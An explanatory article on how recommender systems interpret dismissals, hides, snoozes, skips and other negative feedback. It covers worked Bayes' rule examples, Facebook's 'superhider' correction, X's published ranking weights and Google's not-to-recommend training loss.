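# Dismissals and Other Negative Feedback in Recommender Systems, and How They Distort Ranking

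## What counts as negative feedback in a recommender

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a very large collection and shows them to a person in an order based on what it predicts they will want. Video apps, music services, online shops and social media feeds all use one, as do assistants that make unsolicited suggestions. Each item comes from a source, which can be a publisher, an account, an app or one component of an assistant. People open some items and reject the rest, and the recommender uses both responses to decide what to show next.

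Negative feedback is a user's rejection of a recommended item. It includes dismissals, which remove the item from view, usually without the user giving a reason. Examples are closing a card, swiping it off the screen, and hiding a post. The recommender records the dismissal but mostly has to infer the reason, and that inference can go wrong in many ways.

### From a large collection to one screen

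Large recommenders usually work in two stages, retrieval and ranking. Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, describe both on a Google platform for short-form content with billions of users. Retrieval cuts a huge collection down to a few hundred candidates. A neural network condenses the person's history into a list of numbers, **s**, and every item *y* has a list of its own, **v**_y. The better the two match, the higher the probability that the model gives the item:

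p(y | **s**) = exp(**s** · **v**_y) / Σ exp(**s** · **v**_y′)

The first stage narrows the collection to a few hundred items. The ranking stage then scores those items again and puts the best on the screen. The code that X (2026) published for its "For You" feed uses the same two stages. According to documentation of that code hosted on Mintlify, the ranking model makes several predictions for each post. These include the chance that the person will share the post or follow its author, and the chance that they will press "not interested", mute or block the author, or report the post. X combines these predictions into one score.

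An exposure is a single showing of an item to a user. The user's reaction goes into the training data. Items the user opened serve as examples of good recommendations, and in some systems, items the user rejected serve as examples of bad ones. Items that were never shown produce no reaction.

Assistants follow the same cycle but also interrupt the user. *Compass* (2026) tests an assistant for social media feeds whose notifications people can answer or reject. Its eight users gave feedback that the assistant could act on for 33.7% of notifications about uncertain matches and 9.0% of those about confident ones. They rejected a smaller share of notifications from session to session. The notifications may have improved, or people may have stopped bothering to reject them, but eight users are too few to tell.

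### The signals, from least effort to most

| Signal | What the person does | What follows at once |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | Scrolls on without opening the item | Nothing visible |
| Skipping | Moves to the next video or track early | The next item plays |
| Dismissing | Closes the item or swipes it away | The item disappears |
| Snoozing | Asks for a pause from a menu | The item or source stays away for a set time |
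| "Not interested" | Picks that option from a menu | The item disappears, and the system has a stated preference |
| Hiding | Picks "Hide post" or similar (a slower kind of dismissal) | That one post disappears |
| Muting | Silences an account | Its posts disappear, but the connection stays |
| Blocking | Cuts off an account | Its posts disappear and contact ends |
| Reporting | Complains to the platform | Moderators receive the complaint |

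This order is approximate. On Facebook, hiding and snoozing are in the same menu and take the same number of taps, according to the instructions in Hadley's *Hiding a Facebook Post* (2023), but "Hide post" removes a single post, while "Snooze" removes everything from a person, page or group for 30 days. YouTube similarly offers "Not interested" for a video and "Don't recommend channel" for a whole channel. The second option is distinct from both blocking a channel and unsubscribing from it, according to PPC Land's *YouTube's hidden controls*.

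Platforms collect much more of the signals that take users little effort to give. In the data of Wang and colleagues, skips are far more common than dislikes. Skips, quick scrolls and half-watched videos make up most of what people do. In three public datasets described in *Beyond Positive Signals* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), positive behaviour accounts for only 7.4%, 37.9% and 6.3% of the total.

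Whether negative feedback is more or less common than positive feedback depends on whether an item that someone merely passed over counts as a rejection, so papers that seem to contradict each other can both be right. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2018), who worked with the online shop JD.com, warned in *Recommendations with Negative Feedback via Pairwise Deep Reinforcement Learning* that negative feedback so outnumbers positive feedback that it could overwhelm it. *CoNRec* (2026) describes negative feedback as far sparser than positive feedback, and holds that passed-over items usually should not count as rejections, since a missing click tends to mean indifference.

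The opposite of all these signals is acceptance, which means opening a recommended item, following its source or keeping it. Acceptance is weaker evidence of approval than it looks. Hu, Koren and Volinsky point out in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* that a customer may buy a product as a gift or be disappointed by it later, and that a viewer may be asleep while the television is on. Acceptance is even weaker evidence that an item was true.

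### Is a dismissal explicit or implicit?

Researchers divide feedback into explicit and implicit. Explicit feedback is a deliberate statement of preference, such as a star rating. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which the system infers a preference, such as a click or time spent on a page. Dismissals don't fit either definition well, and researchers have classified them both ways.

Wang and colleagues list dismissals with likes and dislikes as explicit actions. Jannach, Lerche and Zanker, in *Recommending based on Implicit Feedback*, also class hiding or blocking a message and banning a music track as explicit. They explain that people confuse explicit and implicit feedback because algorithms for implicit data typically work on signals with only one or two possible values. A hide button yields such a signal, so the same algorithms can process it, and people then call it implicit too.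 *Negative Sampling in Recommendation* (2024), a survey of the field, uses "explicit" only for ratings and classes pressing "dislike" as implicit feedback. *Intent-Aware Contextual Recommendation System* (2017) counts even a click as explicit.

Separating the tap from the reason for it resolves most of this disagreement. Jannach and colleagues define explicit feedback as a deliberate, unambiguous and intentional assessment. Closing a card is deliberate but ambiguous. They argue that a bookmark is never explicit feedback, because the person saves the page for her own use and doesn't intend to inform the system. Someone who closes a card to reach the text underneath doesn't intend to inform the system either.

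A dismissal explicitly shows only that the person wanted the item off her screen. The system has to infer whether she disliked the item, its source or its timing, and in that sense the feedback is implicit. "Not interested" also states a preference, but it still doesn't give the reason. YouTube's help page, *Manage your recommendations & search results*, describes an optional "Tell us why" prompt after the tap, where viewers can answer that they have already watched the video or that they don't like it. A viewer who gives the first answer may have loved the video. Jannach and colleagues call the distinction between explicit and implicit feedback a continuum, which seems right for dismissals.

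Skips are much like rejections, but not the same. *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization* (2024) trained a model on data from the music service Pandora and compared the numerical representations it learned for each kind of feedback. On a scale where 1 means two representations point the same way, skips scored 0.82 against thumbs-down and 0.16 against thumbs-up. People also skip songs they have praised when those songs play too often.

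### What people mean to tell the system

All of these definitions take the engineer's side of the screen. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, asked the people on the other side. They interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms, chiefly the video app Douyin and the photo and video app Xiaohongshu, about how they tried to shape their feeds. The answers led them to split implicit feedback in two:

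- *Explicit feedback* is direct input about preferences. "Not interested" was by far the most common form, with 21 participants using it. Three had reported a post or user and two had blocked someone.
- *Intentional implicit feedback* is ordinary behaviour that a person performs on purpose because she expects the platform to draw a conclusion from it. Twenty participants ignored posts or swiped past them for this reason, and 12 stopped using an app or switched to another one.
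- *Unintentional implicit feedback* is natural use of the platform with no thought of influencing it.

Li and colleagues then matched behaviours to purposes, counting each pairing once per participant. Customising the feed was the purpose of 31 of the 35 instances of explicit feedback and 44 of the 58 instances of intentional implicit feedback. People chose between the two by how strongly they felt. They used explicit feedback in 10 of the 12 instances where they wanted to get rid of inappropriate content. They used intentional implicit feedback in 24 of the 29 instances where they wanted more variety, most often by searching for something new. One participant used "Not interested" only for things she "deeply detested". Another avoided the button because she thought that if many people pressed it, the post might not reach those who needed it.

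The sample was small and young (25 of the 34 were between 18 and 25), and the interviews relied on what people remembered doing. Still, the category is hard to dispute once someone has described it. Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues (2021), in *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?*, had already found, in interviews with 40 people, that users change how they interact with a recommender to get the behaviour they want from it. In the log, however, a swipe meant as a signal looks the same as one made out of boredom. Swiping may also be less effective than explicit feedback. In most runs of *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok, explicit signals left fewer videos on the unwanted topic than implicit ones did.

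### From document search to the "Not interested" button

Negative feedback is older than recommenders. Jannach and colleagues trace one root of the field to the 1960s, when systems for the "selective dissemination of information" matched new documents to readers' profiles. In the same decade researchers in document search developed relevance feedback. The searcher marked some results as relevant and others as not, and the system adjusted the query. The best-known method, Rocchio's algorithm, treats queries and documents as lists of numbers:

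new query = α × (old query) + β × (average relevant document) − γ × (average non-relevant document)

The last term is the simplest form of negative feedback, a push away from what the person rejected. In practice, positive judgements proved much more valuable than negative ones, so most systems made γ smaller than β, and many set γ to zero.

Recommenders inherited the imbalance. The early ones relied on ratings, which at least let people say what they disliked. As they spread to settings where nobody rated anything, designers turned to purchases, clicks and viewing records. Hu and colleagues, who built a recommender for television shows in 2008, put "No negative feedback" first among the peculiarities of such data: a person may not have watched a show because she dislikes it, or because she has never heard of it. Their solution was to give every pair of viewer and show a preference, 1 if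 she had watched any of it and 0 if she had not, along with a level of confidence:

confidence = 1 + α × (number of times watched)

With α set to 40, a value found to work well, the model treats one full viewing as a preference of 1 with confidence 41. It treats a show the user never watched as a preference of 0 with confidence 1. The model therefore uses a huge amount of negative evidence but gives each piece very little weight.

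*Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System* (2023), which describes the system at the video app Kuaishou, presents the skip as a new kind of feedback that streaming feeds made widespread. Many models still make little use of skips. According to Cheng and colleagues at Tencent, standard practice in 2026 was to build a person's behaviour history from positive actions alone. They replaced part of that history with recent skips and other signs of disengagement, keeping its length the same. This improved AUC, a measure of how reliably a model scores items that people engage with above items they pass over. The relative gains ranged from 1.9% to 9.6% across five model designs and three datasets.

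Controls for negative feedback developed alongside the models. *Introducing Snooze to Give You More Control Of Your News Feed* (Muraleedharan, 2017) announced a Facebook feature that lets people hide posts from a person, Page or group for 30 days. Six months later, Facebook's *Keyword Snooze* (2018) described a test that extended the feature to posts containing a chosen word or phrase, whoever posted them. Meta's *User Control* now also lists a feature that lets people enter topics they want to see more or less of. *CLEAR* (2026) studies a system on Instagram that lets people edit their interests in plain language, including what they do not want. Unlike a tap, a written request can include the person's reason, if they choose to give it.

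### Two health sources

An invented example will help to show what is at stake when she does not. A reader with high blood pressure gets health items in her feed from two sources. An item is correct if it agrees with the best medical evidence. Source A is correct 95% of the time, and she accepts 60% of its items. Source B is correct 60% of the time, and she accepts 90%. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that she dismisses whatever she does not accept. For every 100 items from each source:

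| | Correct | Wrong | Accepted | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 95 | 5 | 60 | 40 |
| Source B | 60 | 40 | 90 | 10 |

The recommender's log contains only the last two columns. A draws four times as many dismissals as B, so a system that learns from this log would probably show her less of A. But at least 35 of the 40 items she dismissed from A were correct, since only 5 of A's items were wrong, and at least 30 of the 90 she accepted from B were wrong, since only 60 of B's items were correct.

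## What a dismissal says about the item

In the example of the two health sources, the reader dismissed 40 of source A's 100 items. The recommender logged 40 identical events, but she may have had quite different reasons for them:

- *Wrong:* she spotted an error.
- *Irrelevant:* the item was about high blood pressure in pregnancy, and she is 70.
- *Already known:* she read the same news elsewhere that morning.
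- *Badly timed:* she was about to go into a meeting.
- *Finished with:* the item compared blood pressure monitors, and she bought one last week.
- *Unwelcome:* the item was correct and about her, and she did not want to think about it.

People in interviews and surveys describe most of these. One participant in the study by Li and colleagues had moved on from one anime series to another, but the platform kept filling the feed with merchandise for the first. *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 people about recommendations that made them uncomfortable. One of them watched horror during the day but found it awful to get at night. *CLEAR* reports why people rejected interests that the system had inferred for them. In 41% of rejections they had viewed such content without any personal interest in it, in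 29% their interest had been temporary, and in 21% they had no interest in the subject.

The right response depends on why she dismissed the item, and showing her less of source A is reasonable for only some reasons. If she already knows the news, the recommender should drop that item and keep sending others like it. If the item came at a bad time, the recommender should show it again later. If the item contains an error, that should count against source A in everybody's feed, not just hers.

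### Weighing the causes with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared. It needs to know how common the cause is and how often it produces the effect:

P(cause | dismissal) = P(dismissal | cause) × P(cause) / P(dismissal)

To apply it to source A, suppose that each item has at most one thing against it, and that none is irrelevant to her or on a subject she has finished with. The figures are again invented:

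| Condition of the item | Items out of 100 | Chance that she dismisses it | Dismissed | Share of the 40 dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwelcome | 25 | 88% | 22 | 55% |
| Badly timed | 25 | 40% | 10 | 25% |
| Already known | 12 | 50% | 6 | 15% |
| Wrong | 5 | 40% | 2 | 5% |
| Nothing against it | 33 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

For the wrong items, the rule gives 0.40 × 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.05, so only 5% of the items she dismisses are wrong.

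That 5% is also the share of A's items that were wrong before she dismissed anything. She dismissed 40% of the wrong items (2 of 5) and 40% of the correct ones (38 of 95), so her dismissals are no evidence about accuracy. If she were better at spotting errors, they would be weak evidence. Had she dismissed all five wrong items and the same 38 correct ones, 5 of her 43 dismissals, or about 12%, would have been of wrong items.

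A real recommender has only the total of 40 dismissals, not the breakdown in this table, and any breakdown that adds up to 40 fits its log equally well. Collecting more dismissals doesn't solve the problem, since a total of 4,000 would be just as ambiguous. To tell the causes apart, the system needs other information that varies with the cause.

A dismissal is much better evidence about an item's content if the person opened the item first. Someone who dismisses an unopened item hasn't read the text, so she is reacting to the headline, the source or the moment. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) includes survey questions about opening something that looked interesting, finding that it isn't, and then pressing "Not interested". Timing matters for likes too. According to Will Oremus's Slate article *Who Controls Your Facebook Feed* (2016), Facebook found that liking a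 post before reading it matches a person's actual opinion much more weakly than liking it afterwards.

### Facebook's heavy hiders

Facebook also had a problem with hides, which Oremus describes in detail. Its ranking software, like X's, combined several predictions about each post into one score, including the chance that the person would hide it. The software treated a hide as a strong sign of dislike and gave everyone's hides the same weight.

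Facebook's data scientists knew that 5% of users did 85% of the hiding. They then found that some of these people hid almost every post they saw, including posts they had liked or commented on. These "superhiders" were hiding posts to mark them as read, much as other people archive their email, and not because they disliked them.

The software treated each of these hides as a request to see fewer similar posts, so the superhiders lost posts they would have enjoyed. Their habit also biased the data that Facebook used to rank posts in general.

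When a superhider, someone who hides almost every post, hides a post, that is only weak evidence that she disliked it. Suppose that two people each dislike 20% of the posts they see. The first is a superhider who hides 98% of the posts she dislikes and 95% of the rest. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she disliked a post she hid is about 20.5%, barely above the 20% for any post she sees. The second person hides only 2% of the posts she dislikes and 0.02% of the rest, so the probability that she disliked a post she hid is about 96%.

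Sami Tas, a Facebook engineer, changed the code to identify the superhiders and give their hides less weight. Like other changes to the feed, this one had to pass an offline simulation, a trial on a small group of employees and another on a small fraction of users. Facebook also kept some users on the old version for weeks or months after a release to detect effects that appeared slowly.

Tas and Wang announced the correction in July 2015 in *A Better Understanding of "Hide"*. They wrote that the people affected now saw more posts from their friends and the Pages they followed, and that this helped them see more of what interested them, but gave no figures. They also warned Page owners that total hides across Facebook would rise, because people who hide nearly everything would now have more posts to hide. Anyone who judged the change by hides alone would therefore have concluded that it had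 made the feed worse.

Facebook had treated every hide as meaning the same thing, and for most people that may have been roughly right. It found the exception because superhiders liked posts before hiding them. Someone who cleared her feed the same way but never pressed "like" would have been much harder to distinguish from a person who hated everything. The correction also didn't change how Facebook interpreted everyone else's hides. Tas and Wang still called a hide "usually a strong indication" that the person didn't want to see the post, which is true whether the post was unwelcome or just badly timed.

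### Snoozes

A person who chooses a snooze over a permanent control indicates that she may want the item or source back. Facebook's announcement of its snooze feature, which Reader's Digest quotes in *How Does Facebook's "Snooze" Button Work?*, gave the examples of an uncle who posts too many photos of his new cat and a friend whose endless pictures of ramen are tempting. Both complaints are about quantity or timing.

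In September 2017, Search Engine Journal reported that Facebook was testing snoozes of 24 hours, 7 days and 30 days. The released version lasts 30 days. The snoozed person, Page or group doesn't find out, according to Meta's *Well-being tools* page. NapoleonCat, a company that sells social media tools, says the posts return automatically when the snooze ends unless the user renews it. Facebook prompts the user around then so that she can renew it, and Android Authority says this is also a good time to consider unfollowing the person.

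In September 2025 Spotify announced a Snooze button for songs and a redesigned Hide button. Hide removes a track from one playlist on all of the listener's devices. Snooze keeps the track out of the listener's recommendations for 30 days, after which Spotify may suggest it again. Snooze covers all personalised playlists, and Spotify began by testing it with paying subscribers, according to TechRadar's *Spotify's new 'snooze' button will let you blacklist unwanted songs*.

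People sometimes use a snooze as a polite way to get rid of something. Android Authority recommended Facebook's version for friends whose posts are very annoying but whom one would rather not unfriend. A snooze that someone renews every month probably belongs with the unwelcome items. Other people want to snooze something but can't find the button. When circusenvy asked about it on Spotify's community forum, in *where is the snooze feature*, the reply was that the feature is called "Hide Song". If a listener follows that advice, the log will show a hide even though they wanted only a month's rest from the song.

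### Skips and items that nobody clicked

One participant in Li and colleagues' study swiped past content that didn't interest them personally but refused to mark it "Not interested" because it showed "facets of the real world". It would be wrong for a system to treat this skip as a weak "Not interested", because the participant had considered that button and decided against it.

The person who skips an item may not be the person whose taste the system is trying to learn. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) lists reasons a play can be misleading, such as people putting on music to fall asleep, playing songs for their children, or sharing accounts. Spotify added a button that lets listeners keep such plays from affecting their recommendations. A child's skip on a parent's account is similarly misleading about the parent's taste.

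A non-click is weaker evidence still, because the person may never have noticed the item. Qian Zhao, Martijn Willemsen and colleagues surveyed users of a live film recommender about films that it had shown them and that they had done nothing about, in *Interpreting user inaction in recommender systems* (2018). The shares below are those given in IntoTheMinds' *Recommendation systems*:

| Reason for doing nothing | Share |
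|---|---|
| Did not notice the film | 38.6% |
| Not now | 18.2% |
| Had already watched it | 14.6% |
| Other films looked better | 9.5% |
| Would look into it later | 6.9% |
| Would not enjoy it | 5.8% |
| Had already decided to watch it | 5.8% |

The share of films that people expected not to enjoy was no larger than the share they had already decided to watch. Dislike accounted for less than a tenth of the films even when unnoticed ones are excluded. These figures don't apply directly to dismissals, since someone who closes a card has at least seen it, but they do show how often people answer "not now" or "already watched" when asked.

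The log can also record an item as ignored when the person did not ignore it. *ContentWise Impressions* (2020), which describes a public dataset from a television and film service, notes that a viewer who selected nothing from a list may have reached one of its programmes another way, such as by searching.

### Do ignored items count as negative?

Researchers most often assume that any item a person didn't interact with is negative, but they disagree about items the person was shown and left alone. Pérez Maurera, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found this disagreement among the 43 papers they reviewed in *Impression-Aware Recommender Systems* (2023), all of which used records of what appeared on people's screens. In a 2016 contest to build a job recommender, one entry counted such records in a job's favour and another counted them against it, as Pérez Maurera, Ferrari Dacrema and Cremonesi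 point out in *Replication of Recommender Systems with Impressions* (2022).

They then tested on three public datasets whether an item's appearance on the screen should count for or against it. For news and second-hand goods, most models did better when they counted it in the item's favour. For television and films, counting it either way helped little. In a related study, *Towards the Evaluation of Recommender Systems with Impressions* (2022), the same three researchers found that the models that became more accurate on news did so by recommending a far narrower range of items. They call those results preliminary.

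A record that a person was shown an item and ignored it can count in the item's favour. An earlier recommender usually showed her the item because it predicted she would like it, and that evidence of her taste can outweigh the missing click.

How a model uses ignored items also matters a great deal. In *From Preference into Decision Making*, Zhao, Willemsen and colleagues used a year of logs from the film site MovieLens, in which 22,000 users saw films 45 million times and acted on 1.16 million of those occasions. They scored each model on how high it ranked the films people went on to choose, with 1 as a perfect score. A model that learned a separate yes or no for each film scored 0.104 when its negative examples were random films, but only 0.0006 when they were films the person had seen and ignored. A model that learned only to rank the chosen film above another one scored slightly better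 with ignored films (0.114) than with random ones (0.106).

The first model probably learned to give low scores to films like those the site usually shows, and nothing about the thousands of films the site never showed. The second model only had to learn which of two films the person preferred. On this evidence, treating an ignored item as a sign of dislike can ruin a recommender, but comparing it with what the person chose instead is useful.

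### What it costs to find the cause

Engineers can estimate whether the person noticed an item, adjust for her habits, or ask her.

The first approach splits the chance of a click in two:

P(click) = P(noticed) × P(click | noticed)

Suppose a person would click on half of the items she notices, and she notices 90% of those at the top of the screen and 30% of those at the bottom. If she doesn't click on the top item, there is an 82% chance that she saw it and passed it over. For the bottom item the chance is only 18%, so the system should give that missing click little weight. Weighting missing clicks this way requires an estimate of the chance of noticing each item. It also requires a much larger log, since records of what appeared on the screen can outnumber records of what people did by several orders of magnitude, according to Pérez Maurera and colleagues. The method doesn't help with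 source A, because the reader noticed all 40 of the items she dismissed.

Facebook adjusted for the habits of its superhiders. It did something similar with reading time, comparing how long a person spent on a post with how long she spent on others in her feed. That works because everybody produces plenty of reading time, but few people produce enough complaints for the same method. In data on 7,601 users of a video service, *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that 60% had reported fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the videos they saw, and only 3.9% had reported 1 in 100 or more. For most of these users, the system would need thousands of viewings before it could estimate a habit. Someone may also dismiss a lot because her feed is bad, in which case the adjustment gives less weight to dismissals from the person with the most reason to complain.

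Dividing all of the reader's dismissals by the same number doesn't help source A either. She dismissed 40 items from A and 10 from B, so A still has four times as many as B after the division.

A recommender can also ask the user why she dismissed an item. Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) argued, on both philosophical and practical grounds, that users should have a larger part in the recommendation process, and a stated reason can contain information that behaviour doesn't. *Toward User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback* (2026) gives the examples "Terrible battery life" and "Too sweet for my taste", and suggests that language models could distinguish firm limits from mild dislikes.

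In a survey for *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), only about 56% of respondents already knew that YouTube had a "Not interested" button. Of the 15 people Liu and colleagues interviewed, 13 found the options behind such buttons too vague for their actual reasons, and 11 worried that something they wanted to hide for a while might disappear for good. According to *CoNRec*, current systems typically do filter out disliked items permanently. Thirteen said they would rather explain in their own words, but 10 found it hard to do so unprompted. When *Compass* let people write down what they wanted to avoid, they tended to write very general things, such as "memes".

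Answers about accuracy would also be rare. If the reader gave a reason for one dismissal in ten, and 5% of her dismissals were about errors, the system would get one error report for every 200 dismissals, or for every 500 items that source A showed her. The system could ask for reasons more often, but that would annoy her.

Her answers might also be inaccurate. Ghori and colleagues interviewed someone who described closing a recommendation on Facebook and choosing "irrelevant" when asked why. That is an easy answer for someone who doesn't want to read about her blood pressure. People do avoid unwelcome truths, so she could label many of her 22 unwelcome items "irrelevant".

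A cheaper way to ask is to pay a small number of people to answer in detail. In the summer of 2014, Facebook hired several hundred people in Knoxville, Tennessee, to come into an office every day and write a short paragraph about every post in their own feeds. Facebook later replaced them with people working from home across the United States, and then began to recruit abroad. A panel like this can supply the numbers that Bayes' rule needs, such as how often people in general hide a post because they have already read it. It can't supply the reason for a particular dismissal by someone outside the panel, and people who know their employer will read their answers may be reluctant to admit that they didn't want to hear the truth.

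## How negative feedback lowers a ranking

A recommender can use 40 logged dismissals of source A's items when it scores each item, when engineers retrain the scoring model, or when it decides whether to show anything at all. Large platforms usually use dismissals in more than one of these ways. Scoring is the easiest to examine because X has published the scoring numbers for its own feed.

### X's weighted sum

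To combine its dozens of predictions about a post into one score, X multiplies each predicted chance by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Actions that X wants to encourage have positive weights, and rejections have negative ones.

X first published its weights in 2023, when it was still called Twitter. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major social media platform had published such a formula before. He also noticed that the weights weren't in the code. Twitter adjusted them so often that it stored them elsewhere, so it had to publish them separately. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reports that Twitter soon replaced the first set, which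 dated from Jack Dorsey's time at the company.

In May 2026, X released code that showed how its current feed works. It published the weights in August, and *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists them in full. X has since changed some of them. Peter Mick, who reads each release with the help of Anthropic's Claude, gives the early December values in a thread (Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*).

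| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (with mutes and blocks) | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute | (included above) | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Block | (included above) | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

In 2023 a single prediction covered every negative reaction short of a report, so the −74 weight has no exact counterpart in the later columns. Press accounts of the August weights agree on the negative values but disagree on some of the positive ones. For example, Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* gives 8 for a new follow, while the full list gives 4.

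The weight on "Not interested" has risen in four steps since August, the first two of exactly 10% each. It is up by 29% overall, but the weight on a like is up by 42%, so one "Not interested" weighed as much as 86 likes in August and 79 in December. Mick describes the latest step as increasing the penalty for "Not interested", which is true compared with the week before.

Take a post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of "Not interested", and ignore every other action. With the August weights its score is:

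0.20 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 43.2 = 0.10 − 0.432 = −0.332

With the December weights it is about −0.416. In August, a 1 in 432 chance of "Not interested" was enough to cancel the 20% chance of a like.

A post with a negative score stays in the ranking. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which goes through the August code, X compresses all negative totals into a tiny band just above zero. These posts rank below every post with a non-negative total but keep their order among themselves. Because the compressed scores are positive, X's later discounts still lower them. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the person doesn't follow by 0.75, which without the compression would raise a score of −0.332 to −0.249.

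When someone presses "Not interested", X adds the dismissal to the recent history that the model uses to make predictions, which can raise the predicted chance that they will reject similar posts. The formula does not count the dismissal itself. X can also use the dismissal as an example the next time it trains the model. X can reuse a batch of scores for up to three minutes, so someone who refreshes immediately after dismissing a post may see posts that the model scored before the dismissal.

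### Why the largest weight can matter least

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will like or report the post, regardless of what other people have already done. Many people misread the weights after the August release, dividing 234 (for a report) by 0.5 (for a like) and concluding that one report cancels out 468 likes. X also sets the weights partly according to how common each action is, since a rare action needs a large weight to have any effect on the score. That may be why a mute has almost twice the weight of a block, even though blocking is more drastic.

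A weight affects the order of a feed only as far as the predictions it multiplies differ between posts. If every post had the same chance of a report, the report term would lower all the scores by the same amount and leave the order unchanged. Here are two posts with invented probabilities and the August weights:

| Action | Weight | Chance for post P | Chance for post Q | Effect on P's lead over Q |
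|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 6% | +0.0200 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | 0.01% | −0.0173 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | 0.0005% | −0.0012 |

P ranks just above Q, by about 0.0016, even though viewers are five times as likely to press "Not interested" on P and twice as likely to report it. The action with by far the largest weight has the smallest effect. Measuring how much "Not interested" influences ranking on X would require the model's predictions for a large sample of posts, which X has not published. If people press "Not interested" on X about as rarely as most users reported videos in the data described in the last section, a 1% chance, as in the earlier example, would be exceptionally high.

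Rare actions are also harder to predict. A model that has seen few examples of a person's dislikes may give most posts nearly the same small chance of being disliked, and then even a huge weight on that prediction does little to change their order.

The published weights may also differ from the ones X uses. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced X's older public repository backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where running code depended on something missing from the release, such as a model or a setting. Even where the code includes a value, such as the 0.75 discount, X's live system may override it. They didn't audit the 2026 repository, but outsiders can't confirm that repository's weights just by reading the code.

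Researchers who simulate the feed have to fill gaps in the published weights themselves. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) uses the 2023 weights for replies, retweets and likes, and assigns quotes a weight of 2 because the published list had none for them. Its model doesn't predict negative actions, so the simulation can't show whether dismissals would slow the spread of a false post.

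### Teaching a model what not to recommend

A weighted sum can only demote items that retrieval has already picked as candidates. Wang and colleagues observed in 2023 that engineers mostly trained retrieval models to predict what people would like and left rejections to later stages. An unwanted item could therefore keep taking up a place among the candidates, and users would see it whenever the ranking stage failed to demote it.

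Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from what happened. For an item a person liked, the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the item. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls, so training pushes p up.

When a user dislikes an item, training should lower p, the probability the model assigns to that item. The simplest way is to reverse the sign of the usual loss, −log p, and minimize log p instead. But log p has no minimum. It falls towards minus infinity as p approaches zero, so the model can always reduce its loss by making an already improbable item even less probable. The slope of log p is 1/p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero.

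Wang and colleagues treated "not recommended" as the outcome for the model to predict. If the model recommends an item with probability p, the probability that it doesn't is 1 − p. Applying the usual loss to that outcome gives what they call the "not-to-recommend" loss:

−log(1 − p)

This is zero when p is zero, so the model has nothing to gain by going further. Its slope is 1/(1 − p), which approaches 1 for improbable items:

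| Probability p of the disliked item | Slope of log p | Slope of −log(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 100 | 1.01 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 1.000001 |

In a collection of many millions of items, nearly all probabilities are in the bottom row or below it.

The slopes in the table are with respect to p, but training adjusts the lists of numbers that describe the person and the item, so the relevant slope is the one with respect to their match, **s** · **v**. For the reversed loss, that slope is 1 − p, so the push stays close to full strength however improbable the item becomes, and the match can keep falling without limit. For the not-to-recommend loss, the slope is p. An item with a 20% chance gets a push of 0.2, while an item with a one-in-a-million chance gets almost none. The correction is therefore strongest for the disliked items that the model is most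 likely to recommend again.

The complete loss adds the two kinds of feedback together:

L = −Σ r × log p (over liked items) − Σ w × log(1 − p) (over rejected items)

Engineers choose the weights r and w. They can give a dislike a larger w than a skip because a dislike is a stronger signal and much less common.

Wang and colleagues considered two other methods. One is reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards and allows negative rewards for rejected items, but in a very large collection it can run into the same exploding slope. In the other, engineers list a rejected item among the wrong answers when they train the model on a nearby liked item. The model then learns from the like and the dislike together, whereas a separate term for dislikes lets it learn from a dislike directly.

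### Google's tests

In 2023 Wang and colleagues tested the loss on live users of Google's short-form platform and also measured its effect in a simulation. The live test compared a model that didn't use dislikes with several that did. One approach included dislikes in the model's input, as part of the person's history, but still trained the model only to predict what the person would like. Another also used dislikes in the training loss.

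The researchers ran the simulation to measure responsiveness, meaning how much a recommender reduces similar items after negative feedback compared with what it would have shown otherwise. Ordinary logs don't allow that comparison because they contain only what the system did show. In each of 2,000 runs, a simulated user went through 49 recommended items at random. At the 50th, the researchers split the run into two branches. The user watched the item for the same long time in both, but in one she then disliked it. The researchers compared how many of the next recommendations in each branch came from the same creator or the same cluster of similar content.

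| How the model used dislikes | Live dislike rate on the homepage | Similar content after a dislike (simulated) | Same creator after a dislike (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an input only | −0.34% (not significant) | −22.7% | −22.8% |
| As an input and in training | −2.44% | −60.8% | −64.1% |

The model that did not account for dislikes had a responsiveness of zero. A cruder method, deleting disliked items from the model's input history, reduced the live dislike rate by 0.84%.

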